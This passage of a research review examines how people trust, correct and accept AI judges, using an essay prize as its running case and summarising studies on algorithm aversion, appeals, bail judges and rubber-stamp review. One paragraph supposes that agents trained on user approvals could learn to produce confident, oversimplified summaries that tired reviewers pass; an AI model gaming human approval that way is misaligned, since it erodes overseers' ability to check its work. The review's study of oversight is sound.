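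Their results are more useful as a warning that stated trust may not match behaviour. The 2024 models were also given ten predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and then bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. Most of the models that had stated more trust in the human bet more often on the algorithm, sometimes when its record was clearly worse. Bo and colleagues point out that people's stated attitudes often fail to predict their behaviour too.

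### Behaviour in front of a machine

The choice of evaluator can also affect how people behave. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people lie more when a machine will check them. In a German laboratory, 170 students each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One student per session would win €15 times the number they reported, unless a check exposed a lie and cut the prize. The highest number was 6, but nearly every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had exaggerated. A person did the checking in some sessions and a simple rule-based program did it in others. The rules were the same in every session, but only half the groups knew them.

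When students knew the rules, the type of auditor made almost no difference. About 48% lied to the person and 49% to the program, by similar amounts. When the rules were secret, 40% lied to the person and 58% to the program. Overall, the differences among these rates could be due to chance, but the size of the lies also changed. Under secret rules, 47% of all students facing the program claimed a 6, compared with 21% of those facing the person. Small exaggerations almost disappeared among students facing the program, who tended to be either honest or as dishonest as possible.

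The comparison between the two secretive auditors is based on only 39 liars and is barely significant (p = 0.04). The evidence that secrecy encouraged bigger lies to the program is much stronger. The check was also factual, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when a machine judges their taste or their prose. But judging a prize involves factual checks too. If the foundation asks entrants how much of an essay they wrote themselves and has a system check their answers without explaining how, it may get bigger lies than if it published the procedure.

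### Losing to a machine

Demirdag (2022) observed in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* that research on algorithm aversion had largely examined reactions to forecasts and recommendations and had neglected reactions to decisions. Reactions to decisions matter most to a foundation after it announces a winner, because entrants can't ignore a rejection as they could a recommendation.

Most of Lee's scenarios don't reveal the outcome of the decision. For example, participants rated how fair it was for an algorithm to evaluate a call-centre worker, but they weren't told whether the evaluation was good or bad. The exception was the café scenario, in which the employee has to come in at a few hours' notice. Participants thought this somewhat unfair whoever had decided it, and most complained about the short notice. Perhaps people who dislike an outcome care less about who produced it.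 But scheduling isn't a subjective judgement, and the participants were reading about a decision that affected someone else.

People may also choose the judge they think gives them a better chance. The title of a paper in press by Liu, Häubl and Castelo (2026) states that consumers with weaker applications are less receptive to algorithmic evaluation. This may be because weak applicants hope for a sympathetic reader or a lucky mistake. The students in Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment thought that humans make more errors and use more discretion than machines. An entrant with a weak essay could therefore prefer the committee because she expects the machine to judge it accurately.

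To find out whether entrants accept a machine's verdict, a foundation would have to study entrants who have lost. It could run two small prizes, one judged by a committee and the other by an AI system, with equally detailed reasons for every rejection. It could then compare how many losers appeal and how many enter again the next year. A survey before the deadline would not measure this, because nobody would have lost yet.

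### What distrust says about the judge

None of these reactions measures how well the machine judges. Antoniou's formula includes what people believe about a machine's ability and how much they dislike using it, but not its actual ability. In the stock-index experiment, the algorithm and the index were the same for everyone, yet people relied on the forecast about half as much after reading that feelings drive share prices.

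Distrust can also persist when the machine is demonstrably better. As Antoniou recounts, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if a human forecaster makes as many mistakes or more. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, which can show that people were wrong to abandon the algorithm. Judgements of essays usually can't be checked this way, so it is harder to correct misplaced distrust or to prove that distrust is well founded. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law article, also lists causes that have little to do with accuracy, including the wish to keep control and moral or emotional qualms. For example, someone may think that only a person should convict a defendant, whatever the error rates.

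A foundation still has reason to take distrust seriously. If good writers refuse to enter its essay prize, the prize is worse, however well the system ranks the remaining essays. The foundation can also sometimes test people's reasons for distrusting a machine. Lee's participants worried that software would reward key phrases and overlook good applicants who left them out. The foundation could check for this by replacing the fashionable vocabulary in several of last year's strong essays with plain words and seeing whether the scores fall.

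## Does being able to see and correct the system change how people respond?

A foundation that uses an AI to judge a prize could address the committee chair's distrust by letting her adjust the scores, and the entrants' distrust by showing them the reasons for each score or hearing their objections. The chair and the entrants may respond differently, since only she can decide how much to rely on the system. In the best-known experiments on correction, participants were in a position like the chair's.

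### A small say in a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model built from data on thousands of students. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

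Three of the four groups had to choose at the start whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay. These three groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. The fourth group had no such choice and saw each of the model's forecasts before entering their own.

| Condition | What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model | Average change by those using it |
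|---|---|---|---|
| Can't change | Accept all 20 or none | 32% | None allowed |
| Adjust by 10 | Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Change 10 | Replace any 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Use freely | Follow or ignore each one | No choice offered | 8.2 percentiles |

About a third of people accepted the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and about three quarters did when they could. Acceptance was similar whether they could change every forecast slightly or half of them completely. The fourth group can't be compared with the others on this measure, but its members stayed fairly close to the model's forecasts even though they didn't have to.

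A second study, with 816 people online, tested how little control people needed before they would choose the model. When participants couldn't change the model, 47% chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 could hardly ever fix a bad forecast. People with that allowance moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care little about how much. They didn't test allowances below 2 or above 10, so the effect may well fade somewhere outside that range.

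This result should worry designers as well as encourage them, because if a token adjustment wins people over, their acceptance is poor evidence that their control is useful. A foundation's chair might be as content with a slider that moves each essay's score by a tenth of a point as with the ability to change how the system defines originality.

The preference also held after people had seen some of the model's mistakes. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied than those who had to accept them unchanged, and limiting the adjustments didn't reduce their satisfaction. In the second round, over 80% of every group still used the model in some way. People who had been free to adjust it were also more willing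 to accept it unchanged afterwards (30%, against 12% of the others), and they rated it more highly relative to themselves. This may be partly because people who had to use the unadjusted model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how poor those would have been.

People want to be able to adjust other people's forecasts as well as an algorithm's. In a further experiment, some participants could use the algorithm's forecasts and others could use those of a past participant. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the person from 21% to 41%. A chair who wants to be able to adjust the system's ranking might want to be able to adjust a colleague's too, so this doesn't show that she distrusts AI in particular.

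All these forecasts had right answers, and people adjusted them when they thought the model had misjudged someone. When a chair raises an essay's score for originality, there is no right answer to compare it with. She may want control more, since the award is meant to express the committee's standard, or less, since she has no known error to guard against. Control also mattered in Schaap and colleagues' Dutch experiments, which included dating, so the effect probably isn't limited to tasks with right answers.

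### Correcting plain mistakes

Participants in the forecasting studies could leave a forecast alone, and learned only later how wrong it was. But someone who checks an AI system's output for a living has to correct one visible mistake after another. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that this kind of correction can make people think less of a system.

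The researchers showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds and told them that an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces. Everyone had to say whether the boxes were right. One group also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes from things that weren't faces and drawing boxes around faces the system had missed. The researchers had actually placed the boxes by hand, and the corrections had no effect. Everyone saw 18 photographs with mistakes, but the timing of these varied between participants, so that the system's accuracy seemed to rise from 70% to 90%, stay at 80% or fall from 90% to 70%.

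People who fixed the mistakes trusted the system less than people who only pointed them out, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy (p < 0.01 for both). The effects were modest, and correction accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after they corrected it, but they detected no such effect. They suggest that fixing a mistake takes more effort than noticing one, which makes mistakes easier to remember than successes.

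There is another possible explanation for the lower ratings. The researchers told only the participants who made corrections that the system would learn from those corrections between rounds, then made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. Some of these participants may have rated the system lower because it kept making mistakes after they had corrected it, or because they resented the wait.

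Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate these explanations. Their first experiment used the same photographs with 107 people. Some fixed the boxes and others only marked them right or wrong. In each group, some were told that the system was learning from their answers and others that their answers would go to the researchers. The system was 80% accurate in every round. Two more experiments used passages of text instead of photographs.

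| Experiment | Participants | Estimated accuracy, people giving more feedback | Trust, people giving more feedback | Estimated accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower | Lower | Depended on the version shown |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No significant difference (p = 0.050) | No significant difference | Fell |
| Text, 2026, online workers | 144 | No significant difference (p = 0.39) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) | Rose |
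| Text, 2026, students | 94 | No significant difference (p = 0.42) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2026 paper that feedback on a task with right answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The tests in the new face experiment don't support this. The difference in estimated accuracy just missed significance, with a reported test statistic that implies a p-value nearer 0.057 than 0.050, and there was no significant difference in trust. Correction significantly affected only one measure. When asked afterwards how the system had changed, people who had fixed the boxes gave more negative answers, but that result was barely significant. The system's accuracy never improved in this experiment, so the claim about improvement can only come from the 2020 study.

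The new experiment had fewer participants than the 2020 study, so it could easily have missed an effect of the same modest size and doesn't refute the earlier result. It isn't an independent confirmation either, because two of its four groups consist of people from the 2020 study. The evidence that correcting plain mistakes lowers trust therefore still comes mainly from that study.

The new groups provide evidence against the alternative explanation that the 2020 participants felt let down. Telling people that the system was learning from them had no detectable effect on their trust or their estimates of its accuracy. However, many people may not have believed it. Those who were told that the system was learning gave an average answer of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

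These findings seem to conflict with the forecasting studies, where people who could adjust a model came to think better of it. The different tasks may explain this. A forecaster who moved a number by three percentiles felt she was improving her own forecast, and she couldn't see whether the model had been wrong. Someone who has to delete a box from a photograph of a teapot knows the system was wrong. If this explanation is right, a chair who can change a score when she chooses may think better of the system, while an assistant who has to repair misread quotations all day may think worse of it.

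### When the correction is a matter of opinion

For the text experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues used a simple program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. To give people something to correct, they altered the program so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted towards history. One group only reviewed the results. A second group corrected the classifications and rated how relevant the five words were. A third group did the same and also replaced the five words with their own, ranked by importance. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program would learn from their feedback, but again it did not.

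None of this feedback had a significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words. The first text experiment showed everyone the passages in the same order, so the researchers repeated it with students, varied the order and got the same result. They suggest that people who choose words are teaching the system their own reasoning, whereas people who fix boxes are correcting its mistakes.

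That may be right, but the experiments can't establish it. In the text experiments, only the choice of words was open to opinion. Every passage clearly came from one kind of textbook or the other, so the program's verdicts were as factual as the boxes around faces. The text system also gave reasons for its verdicts, which the face system didn't, and Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference. They didn't vary subjectivity within a single experiment. The groups were small, with about 48 people each in the first text experiment and 31 in the second, so the experiments could have missed a modest loss of trust.

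Correcting the system had no measurable benefit in these experiments, even if it did no harm. People who rewrote the program's list of reasons didn't trust it any more than people who only watched. The result doesn't support a foundation's hope that letting committee members edit the criteria will win them over.

Participants in every group also thought the program became more accurate from round to round, although its accuracy never changed. Corrections can't explain this, because the people who only reviewed the results had no reason to think the program was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues think participants may have gradually adopted the program's way of reasoning. If so, a chair who reads an AI judge's explanations for a week could become convinced that it has improved when she has only got used to it. She could tell the difference by testing the judge on stored essays with agreed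 scores.

Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study of a tool that recommended academic citations, a task with more room for taste. People who could adjust the weights behind its recommendations judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. In another study they cite, users who thought a system was ignoring their corrections became more frustrated than they would have been with no way to correct it. This is another reason for a correctable judge to show users the effect of each change before they make it.

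### A chance to be heard

Entrants don't operate the system, so they can't gain confidence in it by adjusting it, but they can give their side. People rate a decision as fairer when they have been able to express their views to whoever makes it, which psychologists call the voice effect. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and reports that people rate outcomes as fairer even if they speak after the decision is final. They can't change the outcome by then, so they presumably value the respect that a hearing shows them.

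The review also distinguishes process control, which is influence over what the decision-maker considers, from outcome control, which is the power to appeal against the result or change it. An entrant who can explain that the muddled middle of her essay is a deliberate dialogue has process control. If she can also have the verdict reopened, she has some outcome control. However, in 1990s studies of human teams that Honeycutt and colleagues describe, people who gave their views and found them ignored trusted the decision-maker less.

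In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether talking to a machine counts as being heard. They asked a large sample of Americans to rate the fairness of fictional proceedings in a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a criminal sentencing. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether the party had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy or hard to understand. The party always lost, according to a summary by the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023): the consumer got no refund, the defendant got no bail, and the offender received the maximum sentence.

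Participants rated human judges as fairer than machine judges overall. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, so people saw some value in a hearing even when the judge was a machine. Hearings and understandable decisions both narrowed the gap, and in some comparisons participants rated the two judges as equally fair.

Chen and colleagues propose closing the gap in perceived fairness by having the AI judge offer something the human judge doesn't, such as a hearing or a clearer decision. This doesn't show that people are indifferent between a human and a machine that offer the same procedure. The comparison is still realistic for an essay prize, since a committee with forty entries may send the losers only a form letter. An AI judge that gave every entrant reasons and considered their replies might seem fairer than that committee, though perhaps not fairer than a committee that did the same.

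Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and AI judges than beliefs about whether the judge understood the party or let them speak. If that is right, good evidence that a machine is accurate could narrow the gap further, but such evidence is hard to get for subjective judgements. The participants were also reading about other people's cases, and someone who has just lost her own may care more about being understood than they did.

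A high fairness rating doesn't prove that a hearing was fair. If people feel better after speaking even when they can't change the result, an organisation could raise its ratings by adding a comment box, even if the system ignored every comment. The fairness of a hearing depends partly on whether a good objection could have changed the result, which a survey of entrants' satisfaction wouldn't measure.

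### Explanations and control, one after the other

Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment on dividing goods fairly, a decision with no single right answer. They had 71 people, in 23 groups, divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted them, and an algorithm chose the division with the highest product of everyone's totals. For two people, totals of 60 and 60 give a product of 3,600, which is higher than the 2,700 from 90 and 30 but lower than the 4,000 from 50 and 80. The rule therefore avoids leaving anyone with very little but allows some inequality if the group as a whole gains.

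Participants rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it. The explanation covered the algorithm's method and showed everybody's points and totals.

The explanation had mixed effects. One woman who had received more than she thought was her share wondered whether the other participant had given her everything "because I was a woman". She was reassured to see that he had only wanted a few particular things. Others, including some who had done better than the rest of their group, had been content until they saw that the totals were unequal. A few understood the method and disagreed with it. One participant thought the algorithm should have made the totals as equal as possible, which was a reasonable view, but he couldn't have judged the result by it without the explanation.

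When explanations showed people how their own points had led to a bad division, some blamed themselves or other participants instead of the algorithm. An entrant who reads that her essay scored 4 for clarity might similarly blame her writing, even though she lost because of the weight the foundation gave to clarity.

After the explanation, participants could rearrange the division on a screen, first alone and then as a group. Every group considered the result fair after this stage, although only 22% of the groups changed it. Some participants had tried other divisions and found that each one made somebody worse off. One said that trying to change the division "makes you even more solid about admitting the result".

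The improvement can't be attributed to control alone, because the chance to change the result always came last and included a conversation. Many participants said the conversation made the result feel fair. One gave up an item after hearing that another participant wanted it for a flight, a reason that point totals could not have shown. The groups were also small and cooperative, and the stakes were a few dollars' worth of food. Prize entrants, by contrast, are rivals, and a change that satisfies one takes the prize from another.

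Seeing the numbers also made some people less willing to use their control. In one group, a participant offered an item to someone who wanted it more, and both were happy with this. A third person pointed out that the exchange would sharply reduce the giver's total, and the group left the division as it was. Others who disliked their share found it hard to complain when the screen showed a respectable score. A prize committee could have the same difficulty if its members see the system's totals before they start talking.

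Explaining a method and explaining a particular result can have opposite effects on trust. Lee and colleagues describe a study by René Kizilcec in which an algorithm adjusted the grades that students had given each other's work. Students trusted the process more when they read how the algorithm worked. But showing the original grades and the adjustments reduced trust among students who had received a lower grade than they expected. A foundation might therefore get a better response by publishing its method than by sending rejected applicants a full breakdown of their marks. It may still owe them the breakdown, because they need to see their scores to contest them.

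*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) separates the two remedies more clearly. Its experiment on fictional loan applications varied explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's ratings of how well the process had informed them, and the chance to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect of its own. If entrants respond in the same way, a foundation would gain more from telling them how to object than from assuring them that a person oversees the system.

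### Appeals that change nothing

Being able to appeal a decision doesn't always improve how people see it. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, compared several forms of appeal against unfavourable decisions by an automated content moderator on social media. None of them made people rate the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, rate the system as more accountable, or feel more in control than having no appeal did.

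The reason may be that many people used their appeals to object to the purpose of the moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system as a whole, as well as to the decision itself. An appeal can change the decision about one post, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks the platform shouldn't be policing such posts. Similarly, an entrant who believes that no machine should judge an essay has little to gain from asking it to reassess one.

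The loan and moderation experiments had conflicting results, and they differ in too many ways to show why. Perhaps people value an appeal only if they expect the organisation to listen. Many users of large platforms have learned not to expect this. A small foundation might start with more goodwill, and could keep it by publishing how many appeals it received and how many succeeded.

### Balls and strikes

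Outside the laboratory, professional baseball has tried both full automation and a challenge system for calling strikes. A pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through a defined zone over home plate, which an umpire has traditionally judged by eye. In 2023, the Triple-A leagues, one level below the major leagues, let a tracking system call every pitch in some games. In other games the umpire made the calls, and the batter, pitcher or catcher could challenge a call and have the tracking system decide it within seconds. Each team could lose only a few challenges. Players and coaches generally preferred the challenge system, and Triple-A dropped full automation in mid-2024. Major League Baseball then adopted a challenge system for its 2026 season.

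These players were decision subjects with real games at stake, so their preference is stronger evidence than a survey about fictional defendants. It also fits the finding that people want some control but don't need much. But baseball is only an analogy for subjective judgement, because cameras can measure the ball's position and can't measure a quality like an essay's originality. Players also had their own reasons to dislike full automation. For example, some catchers are skilled at making a borderline pitch look like a strike, and that skill is worthless when a machine makes every call.

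Baseball also reverses the roles in a correctable AI judge, because the umpire decides first and the machine corrects the umpire when a player asks. The nearest equivalent in an essay prize would be a committee that chose the winner and let any finalist ask for a software check on a factual point, such as whether a quotation was accurate. The players' preference therefore supports keeping a human judge, with a machine as a check, more than it supports a machine that people can correct.

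## Do human corrections improve the judgement?

Suppose the chair of a foundation's prize committee can change an AI judge's verdicts. The foundation has to decide what would count as an improvement before it can find out whether her corrections help, because there is no tracking system like baseball's to check them against.

### Four tests of one correction

Suppose the system gives an essay 4 for clarity because the middle section seems muddled, and ranks the essay third. The chair reads it, recognises the section as a deliberate dialogue and raises the score to 7, which puts the essay first. The foundation could test this correction in at least four ways, with results such as these:

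| Test | How the foundation could run it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's later, considered view | She rereads the top three essays a month later without seeing any scores | She still puts the dialogue first |
| Agreement with a panel | Five other readers rank the same three essays | Four of them put a different essay first |
| Consistency across like cases | An assistant looks for other essays that lost marks for a dialogue | One finished eleventh, and the chair never opened it |
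| Acceptance by those judged | The foundation tells every entrant why the score changed and counts the objections | Hardly anyone objects |

The correction matches the chair's considered view and satisfies the entrants, but the panel disagrees with it, and it treats two similar essays differently. The foundation can fix the unequal treatment by re-scoring every essay that contains a dialogue. It can't satisfy the panel unless the chair gives up a view she still holds after rereading. The entrants' acceptance also counts for less than it seems to, because the author who finished eleventh doesn't know that another essay with a dialogue got a second reading.

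A system can also have high overall agreement with a panel and still make poor decisions, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) points out. For example, it could agree with the panel about 38 of 40 essays but disagree about the two competing for the prize. Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since a system that marked down every dialogue would be perfectly consistent.

For a literary prize, the chair's considered view seems the best of these tests, because the foundation appointed her for her judgement. For decisions about fines or benefit payments, consistency matters more. In any of the tests, the people who reread the essays must not see the system's scores, or the test will partly measure the system's influence on them.

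Most experiments on human correction use tasks with known answers, which avoids this choice. They show how well people use a machine's advice, but their results apply to judging a literary prize only by analogy.

### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and people did with the system. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

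| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
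| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, there was an average gain, though it could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Choosing a prizewinner is a decision task, while drafting a criterion is closer to a creation task.

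Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered even more. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people worked with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

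A good system is hard to improve on because it leaves a reviewer few mistakes to correct and many right answers to spoil. Suppose the foundation's software checks 100 quotations and gets 90 right. An assistant reviews every result, and she is right 70% of the time, whatever the software found. She corrects 7 of its 10 mistakes but also changes 27 of its 90 right answers, which leaves only 70 right. If the software had got 50 right, she would have corrected 35 mistakes and spoiled 15 right answers, which also leaves 70 right but is an improvement of 20. To improve the better software while catching 7 of its 10 mistakes, she would have to spoil fewer than 7 of its 90 right answers.

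Neither explanations nor confidence figures from the AI made a significant difference to the results. This is disappointing for advocates of a correctable judge, who expect its reasons to help people correct it. But effects varied greatly between experiments, and newer models have probably changed whether people or AI are better at many of these tasks. The experiments also needed a numerical measure of performance, and nobody can say whether the chair or the system is better at judging originality without first choosing a test.

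### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

A few people may correct a machine well even if people on average do not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such people among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there predicts the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released before trial. It recommends release or detention, and the judge may overrule it.

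A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80 the algorithm rated least risky. The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this from other judges' cases because cases were assigned to judges almost at random.

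Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't take into account. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

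The study could count some overrides as errors because the law lets bail judges detain someone only for the risk of misconduct, and the courts record whether released defendants commit any. An essay prize has neither a single legitimate criterion nor a record of outcomes. If the chair promotes an essay that the system ranked low, she may have applied a value that the foundation wants its prize to reflect.

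This also makes the study's most encouraging result hard to use. A court could identify its best judges from their records and give them more freedom to overrule the algorithm. But a foundation would first have to choose a test of who makes the best corrections, and a different test might pick out different people.

People may override an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with the case. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who want their employer to think they forecast better than an algorithm, though only some of them do. If only the better forecasters overruled it, doing so would prove a worker's skill, so the weaker ones would start overruling it too. A committee member who approved every score might worry that the foundation would wonder why it needed her. The model is purely theoretical, but it suggests that asking people to justify their role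 can lead them to make unnecessary corrections.

### When people follow the machine

Reviewers can also change too little. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring is a particular problem in subjective work, where several answers are reasonable, so a plausible suggestion can be hard to reject.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people doing subjective labelling. In the study, 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some saw only the quotation, and others also saw labels that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had suggested. The suggestions saved no time, but people who saw them were more confident in their work. They also adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution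 of labels.

Schroeder and colleagues then used people's labels as the standard for grading the models. The same models scored significantly higher when the people had seen their suggestions, because the people's labels had moved towards the models' answers. Some of that movement may have improved the labels, if a suggestion drew attention to a theme that people would otherwise have missed. Nobody can tell how much without labels from people who worked independently. A foundation would have the same problem if it judged its system by how rarely the chair changed a score.

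People may also follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed how much judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone if an algorithm had advised it.

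People also correct an AI less often when correcting takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They were also slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis, and the paper's abstract presents the drop in rejections as a danger. The extra work had discouraged mistaken corrections as well as good ones. A foundation that asks its chair to write a reason for every change should therefore expect fewer changes, but not necessarily worse results.

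People caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. If the same is true of essays, a chair will spot a misquotation much more easily than a misapplied definition of originality.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they wrongly rejected more correct figures. Their higher accuracy may partly reflect the task, since the AI was wrong about four of the seven figures that counted towards the results. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same suspicion could make people less accurate.

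### Review in name only

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people get worse at reviewing a system's work the longer they rely on it. They are writing about AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision and ask for approval along the way. Users see so many requests that they stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Users also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, because the system now does the work that kept those skills sharp.

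This position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. A chair with forty essays a year also has less reason to tire than a programmer who approves commands all day. But she too could lose skill if she stops ranking essays herself and only reads the system's rankings.

Careless approvals do further harm when developers feed them back into the system. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz describes a common setup in which an LLM judge scores some work, a person corrects the scores she disagrees with, and the corrections become examples for the judge. If she accepts a bad score because she saw it before forming her own view, the judge gets its mistake back with her apparent approval. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which Dietz wrote with others, calls this blind trust in a model's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". Mitchell and colleagues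 expect a similar problem if developers train agents on users' approvals. The agents could learn to produce confident, oversimplified summaries, because tired people approve them quickly.

An organisation may still advertise this kind of review as a safeguard. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the practice to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental benefits. They recommend asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. They also cite Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate and help an agency avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

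Wilson and colleagues base part of their case on a doubtful reading of the meta-analysis. They conclude that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, because combining people with AI led to losses when the AI was better than the people. But those losses were relative to the AI alone. People working with AI did better than people working alone, and the gain was even larger when the AI was the better of the two (g = 0.74).

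How often people correct a system doesn't show whether they are really reviewing its output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may therefore be rubber-stamping its ratings, but the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings, and they may have been right to accept most of the others.

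Planted errors would be a better check, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest using them to test whether a reviewer is still paying attention. In subjective work, the error has to be one that nobody would defend. For example, the foundation could attach the reasons given for one essay to another and see whether the chair notices.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Giving reviewers a stronger motive doesn't seem to help much. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that public pressure did no better among elected bail judges. Shortly before a contested election, judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct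 hardly changed.

The evidence is better for asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments, the first with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and assessed whether each defendant was guilty. One group saw an AI assessment first and could confirm or change it before giving their own judgement. The other group gave their judgement first. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. This wrong assessment made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

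In this experiment, a verdict counted as correct if it matched what earlier readers thought the statements implied. Because the study measured agreement with a panel, its result may apply to subjective work better than a result based on physical facts would. However, the researchers chose statements that mostly pointed clearly one way, and the choice between finalists for an essay prize is seldom that clear.

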